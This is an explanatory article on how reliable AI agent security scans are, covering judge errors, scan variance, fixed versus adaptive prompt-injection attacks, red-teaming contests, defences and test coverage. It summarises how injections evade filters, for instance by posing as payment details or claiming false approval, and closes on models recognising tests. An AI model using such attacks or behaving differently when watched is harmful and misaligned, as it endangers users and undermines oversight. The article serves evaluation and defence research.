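Suppose a scan runs 1,000 attacks on a shop's AI agent and 20 of them work. The judge that scores the attacks catches 16 of these, but also counts about 29 of the 980 failed attacks as successes. The scan then reports a success rate of about 4.5% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly two thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. Even if the shop fixed every weakness, the scan would still report about 3% because of the judge's false alarms.

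A judge's errors can also favor one agent over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it overcounts for one system and undercounts for the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, one attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

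Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. With a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 100 attempts against a perfectly safe agent have a 95% chance of producing at least one reported success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. When people checked 6,642 chatbot answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, they agreed in only 1,437 cases. In one comparison, an attack that makes a very large number of attempts looked like the most successful, but it came last after correction for false alarms.

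The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless answers. That result probably understates how well judges do in ordinary scans, because one judge had already labeled every answer in the sample harmful, rightly or wrongly, and the sample contained few easy refusals. The answers also came from chatbots without tools.

A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, runs the formula backwards:

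Estimated true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the refund agent this gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2%. But the correction requires the judge's error rates on this agent. If the false-alarm rate on the refund agent were 1%, the scan would report about 2.6%, and a correction using 3% would give a negative number.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on four partly simulated agents. Correcting all four with the same pair of error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions, and the largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Combining the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points. A scan vendor could offer this, but people would have to label some of each agent's runs.

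### How often judges err on agents

The error rates in the calculation above are invented, and measured rates vary widely. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, a human annotator checked 855 of the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses but also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. It therefore classified 34% of the responses as unsafe, compared with the human's 21%.

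Other judges mostly miss problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent their company built to take food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. Many of the defects involved the state of the order over several messages, such as whether the customer had confirmed it. The refund agent's approval rule also depends on state over several messages.

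The model behind the check did notice problems, writing 114 notes about confirmations or the cart in a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no heading for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice", and the system that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores. A more capable model would not have fixed that. The correction formula cannot help either, because a check that never flags anything gives 0% for both safe and dangerous agents.

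Error rates also seem to vary with the length of a run. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest group. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, and recognising a completed task differs from recognising an attack. Still, error rates from short conversations may be a poor guide to agents that work for hours.

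A judge also needs to see what the agent did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 correct runs of medical agents and gave them to six judges. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Together with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record, the judges caught 97% of the planted errors.

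Some disagreement comes from cases that the definition of success leaves unclear, which limits how accurate any judge can be. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed with each other 80% of the time. The judge agreed with individual people 78% of the time, and with both people in 85% of the cases where they gave the same label.

These errors raise the upper bound on the attack success rate after a clean scan. If the judge catches 80% of successful attacks, the bound after 50 attacks with no reported successes is 7.3% instead of 5.8%. If it catches only 22%, as the check on the ordering agent did in its better batch, the bound is 26%. Kumar and colleagues had people review findings with high risk scores, which catches false alarms but not attacks that the judge missed. They separately compared the judge's verdicts with people's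 on 200 responses per system and found weaker agreement on borderline cases.

### Repeating the same scan

Because language models vary their answers, repeated scans of an unchanged agent can give different scores. For n independent attacks with a true success rate p, the standard deviation of the reported rate from chance alone is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 20%, that is about 5.7 percentage points for 50 attacks and 2 points for 400.

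Published repeats broadly fit the expected pattern that scores vary less when runs are larger. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six small experiments three times each. The standard deviation ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The reported percentages are consistent with runs of only six or ten tasks, so large swings are unsurprising. *ANGLER* (2026), which tests web agents, ran 900 trials in each of three repeats and got a standard deviation below 2 points.

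A total score can stay stable across repeated runs while the results within it change. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attacks three times and found a fairly steady overall success rate, but the number of successes changed in 14 of 30 categories. *AgentLens* (2026), which measures the quality of coding agents rather than their safety, found a similar pattern over five runs. The total score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Small changes under one heading of a scan report are therefore less reliable than changes in the total.

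The best direct evidence on commercial scanning tools comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*. They ran PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam three times each on 46 scenarios in ten agent applications. They checked records such as sent emails and completed payments instead of relying on the tools' own judges. PyRIT's total score stayed between 10.25 and 10.75 out of 46, while Dreadnode's ranged from 8.50 to 12.50. The two tools' averages were almost identical, and which one came out ahead depended on the run.

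Developers can exploit this variation by repeating the scan and reporting only the best result. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has a 22% chance of getting through 50 attacks without a failure. If the developer runs the scan five times with fresh attacks, the chance of at least one clean report rises to 71%. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the results of every run.

Stopping a scan at a convenient moment causes a similar problem. Ameur and colleagues simulated testers who checked an ordinary 95% interval after every trial, up to 3,000 trials. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the simulations. Intervals designed for constant checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

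### What a failure proves and a pass does not

A scan that gets the refund agent to issue a $900 refund proves the agent can do so, no matter how many other runs are clean. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to comparing rates don't apply to it. The shop should still confirm the failure in the tool records and reproduce it, since the judge may be wrong. If the scan used a mock payment tool, the shop should also check the failure against the real one.

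In one GreyZone scenario, for example, an office assistant must not pass on a confidential memo about a planned acquisition. Promptfoo did not get the memo in any of its three scored runs. But Zhou and colleagues also describe a run in which Promptfoo falsely claimed that a project lead had approved the request. The assistant accepted this claim, fetched the memo from another agent and posted its contents in a group chat. This run established a weakness that the scored runs had missed.

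A pass is evidence of safety only if the test attacks resemble the ones the agent will face, are independent of one another, and reach the agent. The judge must also catch a known share of successful attacks, and the agent must not change after the scan. The assumption that test attacks resemble real ones is the hardest to defend, because attackers choose whatever works, as experiments with adaptive attacks show.

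In GreyZone, no tool succeeded in 28 of the 46 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a result does not show that an agent is secure, since the attacks may have been too weak. Each run with planted instructions allowed only one attempt. In one run against a banking assistant, the agent had selected the attacker as the recipient of a payment and was asking the user to confirm. The test ended there, so the attack counted as a failure, though a hurried user might have confirmed the payment.

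A model can pass a safety test without completing it. In Kumar and colleagues' test of a stock-trading assistant, one of four models crashed during the access-control attacks and received a risk score of zero, which was included in the average of 11.25. Without that zero, the average would be 15.

A single test can have a large chance of missing a known weakness. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on a computer system with known weaknesses, rather than on an AI agent. Between 25% and 85% of runs fully succeeded, depending on the model that ran the attack. At those rates, the weakest attacker would need 11 independent runs to have at least a 95% chance of succeeding once, and the strongest would need two.

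### What a fixed suite does well

Fixed suites are good for comparing two versions of the same agent because both versions face the same scenarios. Suppose the old refund agent fails 60 of 400 scenarios and the new one fails 48. If each version had faced a different set of attacks, a gap of that size could easily be luck. But when both run the same 400 scenarios, the shop can see which results changed. If the new version fixes 14 failures and introduces two, the evidence is much stronger, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

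The comparison works only if the shop also keeps the judge and settings the same and nobody has trained the new version on the suite. Chouldechova and colleagues give such training as an example of how an identical test can stop measuring the same thing.

A fixed suite can also check whether old faults have returned. Once someone has found the receipt with hidden text, the shop can test the agent on it before every release, with enough repeats to catch a fault that appears only sometimes. Zhang and colleagues recommend automated judging for this purpose, as a minimum check alongside human review. Several of the problems they found in a later batch of conversations were old ones that had come back after a fix.

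Because the scenarios are known in advance, the shop can often replace the judge with an exact check. One GreyZone scenario tests whether a shop's agent can be tricked into an unauthorised refund, and the software looks for payments newly marked as refunded. Writing such a check takes work, but only once per scenario.

Automated tests are also cheap enough to repeat. In GreyZone, PyRIT took about two minutes per run on average, and its recorded model use cost between half a cent and two cents. At that rate, one pass through all 46 scenarios takes about an hour and a half and costs less than a dollar, not counting the agent's running costs or setup work. Replaying stored attacks should cost even less because no model has to write them.

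## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the agent

A thief who wants a $900 refund will try a different attack when one fails. Several research groups have measured how much this matters by testing the same defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks.

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent does simulated work such as paying bills, booking travel and answering chat messages. Each test pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the wrong account, and hides an injection in something the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one of AgentDojo's built-in attacks as its fixed attack. This is a blunt message to the AI assistant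 that pretends to come from the user, with the same wording whatever defence the agent has.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for this research in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

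The automated attacks work in a loop. The software proposes attacks, tries them, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the attacks that have done best. Another version trains the attacking model on the scores. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the rewriting attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team also got past three of four filters, including one from Protect AI, more than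 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

These rates show that the defences can fail, but not how often a real shop would lose money. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. When attacking filters, the attacking software also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary customer would not. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they did not test them all on the same tasks.

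### Adapting on a small budget

Ma and colleagues tested a weaker and more realistic attacker. It can plant text where the agent will read it, but it sees only how many times each version worked and isn't told which defence the agent has. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studies the best attempts so far, guesses why others failed and writes a new one. The attacker gets six rounds for each goal.

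The team ran this attack on 389 AgentDojo cases with ten defences and five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
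| Reminder | Tells the agent to ignore instructions in what it reads | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
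| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit rules drawn from the request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks each step against a plan made from the request | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the request alone and checks where each value came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard has a perfect score against fixed attacks but fails more than a quarter of the time against adaptive ones. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injection. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the fixed attack because it read like a set of orders. The adaptive attack presented the same demand as ordinary payment details, so PIGuard left it in the bill and the agent paid the attacker.

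The adaptive attack beat the fixed attack in five of the table's eleven set-ups, did worse in five and tied in one. Some of these gaps are small enough to be luck, since the team ran each test only once. Ma and colleagues explain the larger gaps by saying that blunt orders work well on a weakly defended agent, and that the adaptive attack had to produce new wording even when an existing attack worked better. A real attacker could use the existing attack, so a scan should include both kinds of attack and count the agent as vulnerable if either works.

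The last column matters just as much to a buyer. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 66.7% with no defence. With PIGuard, the agent also completed about a third fewer tasks than with no defence. If a scan reports only attack success, an agent can get an excellent score while completing few tasks.

How much a defense reduces task completion also depends on the tasks. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by only a few points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a second set of 560 cases with more open-ended tasks, the rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE did much better there, with 43.3% of tasks completed and an adaptive attack success rate of 2.9%. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat that result.

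The underlying model made a bigger difference than most of the defences. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack never succeeded more than 1.8% of the time, even with no defence. A vendor that put a useless filter in front of this model would still get a good score. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a larger model, PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack to zero, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

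Vague requests were riskier too. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, the adaptive attack worked in 54.2% of cases when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list, and in 17.3% when the user spelled out the whole task. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern was similar with the other filters. Telling a support agent to "sort out this customer's complaint" is closer to the riskier kind of request.

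### Are the cases comparable?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a similar gap on two much smaller models. They tested seven defences against fixed attacks and six adaptive attacks, and scored each defence on the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had done well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, were among those that failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

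Part of this rise may come from the choice of cases. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, on only 40. It chose those 40 from cases in which a simple attack had already beaten the undefended agent. A 50% success rate therefore means 20 successes on unusually vulnerable cases.

In the same paper, the team also ran the adaptive attacks on the undefended agent in those 40 cases, which allows a fairer comparison. On Qwen3-4B, these attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. So PIGuard gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks, although it had cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. MetaSecAlign did help, reducing the adaptive average to 12.5%.

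### How long the attack goes on

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) let their attacker run for much longer. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells AI testing. The target was a chatbot with three secrets, such as a database access code, in its system prompt. It had no tools to hijack, so the experiment tested for leaks, not harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, was both attacker and target. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The team tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

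After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the chatbot with no defence had revealed its full system prompt. None of the defended versions had reached 0.9 on the team's scale from 0 to 1, roughly the score for revealing all three secrets. The team then continued for up to 500 rounds. The version that screened incoming messages reached 0.9 in round 39, and the one with security rules in its system prompt reached it in round 49. Of the individual defences that failed, putting security rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277, or about 2,770 attacks.

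The attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round, with little warning from the scores. A scan of 250 attacks could have ended before that round and given the chatbot a good score. Microsoft's July 2025 scan was about that size with all its default strategies on, and it did not adapt its attacks.

Only the two set-ups with an output filter had no leaks. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, so persuasion can't change what it blocks. The team ran each of these set-ups three times, for 500 rounds each time. It reports a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

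This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the software that counts leaks both search for exact text from the system prompt. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the reply would have passed the filter and the count would still have been zero.

The paper also concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of its tests is more encouraging. When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1, and leaking one whole secret scores 0.3, so no secret leaked in full.

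Even so, program code is a sensible place to put a firm limit. The shop's payment software could refuse any refund above $100 without an approval code, even if an attacker had persuaded the agent to issue it. The software would also need to apply the limit to the total refunded to each customer.

### Human attackers

People can find attacks that software misses. In a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of defences and scenarios, while the human contestants as a group broke all of them. The models that write attacks have improved a lot since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

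Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 gives the broadest comparison of models under human attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed it together with the US and UK government AI institutes and several AI companies. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply.

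Contestants beat every model at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus in 13. A buyer worried about a patient attacker may learn more from the number of scenarios in which contestants beat a model than from their success rate.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. In its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US institute CAISI recommends contests like this one partly because they help users see such differences. Successful attacks continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

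Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less. But more skilled contestants could have done better, so "upper bound" seems too strong. The contest also excluded attacks that build up over several turns.

The team then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus. With only small changes, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

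This matters to anyone buying a fixed suite. If the vendor collected its attacks from weak models, a strong agent could pass all of them and still be vulnerable to attacks that people have already found. A suite collected from strong models would be a much better test, at least until developers train against it. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk by a Gray Swan researcher, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also transferred in an earlier contest, in which people beat all 50 agents. Gray Swan sells adaptive testing, so it benefits from the argument that fixed tests are not enough, but its data support that argument well.

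Results from these contests go out of date quickly. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the first round, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran the contest five more times between January and August 2026.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of the same name, run mainly by Microsoft researchers, that tested defences as well as models. In it, 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told contestants how each defence worked and let them try as often as they liked. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded.

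The defences differed most in how much effort it took to beat them. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts, while those that beat a language model instructed to look for injections needed 506. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the number of attempts varied enormously between teams.

The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest against newer models. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with less than 5% in older tests, and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Nobody had adapted the attacks to these models. Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive testing may therefore come from poor fixed suites, which often repeat a few old templates. A large and varied collection of human attacks would close part of that gap.

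### Defences that kept low rates

Some defences held up. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, no one beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the improved defences at once. In AutoDojo, CaMeL and ROPE kept attack success rates low by checking where the details of an action came from, which doesn't require recognising an attack. An attacker can reword an email, but a bank account number taken from it still came from the email and not from the user.

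He and colleagues also developed a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The strongest of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%) on Qwen3-4B, compared with 57.5% without a defence. With so few cases, the true rate for such cases could be as high as 20%. The model sometimes identified an injection in its reasoning but still followed it.

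The variety of attacks used in training seems to matter. When the team trained the same model on attacks from a single adaptive attacker, most of them followed two templates. The model improved overall, but its failure rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on one family of attacks that was not in its training. An agent vendor that trains only on the failures from its last scan could have the same problem.

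Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained models to act as if the injected text were not there. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate for Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while task completion fell by only one percentage point, to 83.5%. That is a much better trade-off between security and task completion than PIGuard or CaMeL offered in AutoDojo. But these figures are for fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had also looked strong on AgentDojo before Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% attack success rate against it.

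### What to look for in a commercial scan

A low attack success rate from a fixed suite mostly shows that the agent resists attacks its vendor could have prepared for. An adaptive scan gives better evidence, but adaptive tests differ greatly. Ma and colleagues gave four older adaptive attacks the same small budget as their own attack. The best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, less than half the rate of the fixed attack. A buyer should ask whether the scan vendor has tried its attacker on defences with known weaknesses, and how many it broke.

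A buyer should also ask how many attempts the scan makes at each goal. The defences that Deep and colleagues broke often lasted for hundreds or thousands of attacks. Extra time doesn't always help much, though. Doubling AutoDojo's budget from six rounds to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. For the shop, "no success in 2,000 attempts at an unauthorised refund" or the number of attempts before the first success would be more informative than a grade. F5's adaptive score includes a similar measure, but combines it with others.

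What the attacker knows about the agent's guardrails also matters. One of the defences in the Nasr study, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by planted text. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this method and 95% of the time with full details.

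More information can also make an automated attacker less effective. When Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote messages that the agent was less likely to obey. Human contestants faced the same trade-off in LLMail-Inject, where about 19% of the emails that the defences caught had triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that got through.

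The safest approach is to run the scan both with and without details of the agent's guardrails, and to report any attack that works in either run. An agent vendor may not want to share those details with the scan vendor, but attackers can already read any that are in the agent's public documentation.

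## Experiments on missing scenarios and on agents that recognise a test

The refund agent can lose the shop's money even when nobody is attacking it. If a customer asks for a refund on "the shoes" and the order search returns two pairs, the agent may refund the more expensive pair. A scan of only attacks may never test for this, however well the attacks adapt. The agent may also be more careful during the scan than in the shop if it can tell that it is being tested.

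### Measuring what a suite leaves out

Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail, so nobody can measure coverage directly. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, estimate it by writing new scenarios and checking whether the lessons of an existing test suite would prevent the new failures. Their tool, SafeAudit, works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the list of the agent's tools and proposes 25 kinds of failure. Each is a chain of tool calls in which one step returns ambiguous, outdated or misleading information and a later step relies on it.
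2. The model turns each kind of failure into 20 realistic requests, which gives 500 scenarios. The users mostly mean no harm, but some are in a hurry or tell the agent not to check with them.
3. For every scenario in the existing suite, a language model writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the failure. Software and human reviewers reduce these to between 7 and 20 rules.
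4. The team adds the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time and reruns the new scenarios. A scenario drops out as soon as the judge marks the agent's behaviour as safe.

The "uncovered rate" is the share of the 500 scenarios that remain at the end. If the shop's existing suite tested only for large refunds, it would produce a rule like "MUST NOT refund more than $100 without approval". The scenario with two pairs of cheap shoes would remain, because this rule wouldn't help with it.

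The team examined three research suites, each in four settings such as email or travel. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. It was 58.2% in online shopping, the setting closest to the refund agent. Simply asking a language model for unsafe scenarios gave 33.0%. An older method based on risk categories did almost as well as SafeAudit, at 57.6%.

These figures are shares of SafeAudit's own scenarios, so they don't show that the shopping suite missed 58% of possible failures. SafeAudit also instructs the model to discard failures that a simple rule would block. The rate also depends on the agent. For the same email suite, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5, which the team attributes partly to GPT-5 being better at applying a rule to new cases. In most settings, more than half of the remaining failures followed a pattern that the existing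 suite didn't contain.

The list of remaining failures is probably more useful to a buyer than the rate. In one failure, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different one.

Agents make many mistakes like this in ordinary work. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios, 118 of them in customer service. More than two thirds of the scenarios involved no attack or malfunction. The best combination of model and agent software handled 74.8% of the scenarios correctly, and accuracy fell as tasks required more steps. Just over half of the stronger models' failures came from omitting a necessary tool call. For example, the refund agent might pay a customer without checking that the goods had come back. This does no harm if the customer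 did return them, so the failure rates overstate how often agents cause harm.

### Failures that take a long time to appear

Many research suites use short tasks. In AgentDojo, the median task takes two tool calls. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 10,000 scenarios, with a median of 97 tool calls. The user's request and the definition of unsafe behaviour stay fixed, while attacking software changes the agent's surroundings, including its files, tools, plans and memories. The software uses the result of each run to choose its next changes.

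The team tested 15 agents, many of them coding assistants, with five models each. Attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time overall, ranging from 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker in these tests has far more access than a customer, who can't normally rewrite an agent's plan or replace its tools, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often the refund agent would fail.

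The delay before each failure matters more for scans. In 10,000 runs that ended in an unsafe action, the agent took a median of 37 actions between first reading altered material and doing something unsafe. A test that stopped ten actions after the agent first read the material would have recorded at least three quarters of these runs as passes.

Some of the failures could also happen by accident. In one type, a tool keeps its name but changes what it does, which makes a safe plan unsafe. An ordinary update to the shop's payment plug-in could have the same effect. Attacks that changed only the tools succeeded 71.4% of the time on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

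Making a test somewhat longer may not help much. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, and most of the increase came from scenarios designed to test long tasks, where it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Short tests can also catch many failures. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, 93 went wrong within the first two turns, though most of those runs had little time to go wrong later.

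### What PyRIT can test

A scan may also create the right situation but fail to record what the agent does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compares PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, with the alliance's own guide to testing agents. It finds that PyRIT supports attacks that try to change an agent's goal or convince it that the user has a higher role well. A tester can run these attacks in a single conversation and judge the results from the agent's replies.

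PyRIT has weaker support for memory poisoning and tool misuse because it judges only the text the agent writes, not its tool calls. It cannot track an agent's internal state or test several agents together, and it has no built-in way to detect gradual changes over a long conversation.

These limits apply to PyRIT on its own. Microsoft's Foundry scan and the GreyZone study both add checks on what the agent does, so a buyer told that a scan uses PyRIT should ask what the vendor has added. The reviewers connected PyRIT to OpenAI models rather than to a working agent, so their ratings describe what it is built to do, not how many weaknesses it finds.

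### Scenarios written by software

Software can write far more scenarios than people can. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* divides agent failures into 16 types. For each type, experts described how the failure happens and wrote seven complete scenarios. GPT-5.4 used these to write 100 more, and a filter using Claude Opus 4.7 and fixed rules kept 60 of them. Adding the seven originals gives 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

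In one scenario, an agent has to update a building permit. A summary lists every inspection as passed, but the original records show that the building still needs a fire inspection. One agent read the records, came under pressure to hurry, and closed the permit anyway.

Two reviewers rated 160 of the generated scenarios on how well they fitted their type, how realistic they were, and how suitable their tools were. In 95.9% of the reviews, all three ratings were at least 3 out of 5, which meant "acceptable". This is encouraging, but the reviewers were students with a background in AI, and each spent only two hours on the task, or about 45 seconds per scenario.

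Even a careful review of realism couldn't measure coverage, because reviewers can rate only the scenarios they are given. All 1,072 scenarios derive from 112 handwritten ones, so a situation unlike any of those 112 is probably missing. GPT-5.4 also built the mock tools, played the attacker and judged the results. If it tends to miss a certain kind of problem, that problem could go unnoticed at every stage.

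Quality control can make the gaps worse. Naik and colleagues removed scenarios that had several equally good solutions because these were hard to score consistently, but many customer complaints are like this. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* acknowledges that its simulations don't fully reproduce unreliable tools or ambiguous surroundings. The shop could fill some of these gaps with its own past complaints, which a scan vendor working from a short description of the agent wouldn't have.

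### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

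*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 12 models with more recent tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the older ones from the same company. The models had to answer a direct question about whether a transcript came from a test, which an agent in the middle of a task may never consider.

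Models seldom mention unprompted that they might be in a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) searched the written reasoning of 15 models for signs that they were treating a task as a test. In 11 of them, the rate of such signs stayed below 5% in every condition. But a model can distinguish tests from real use without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six models it examined.

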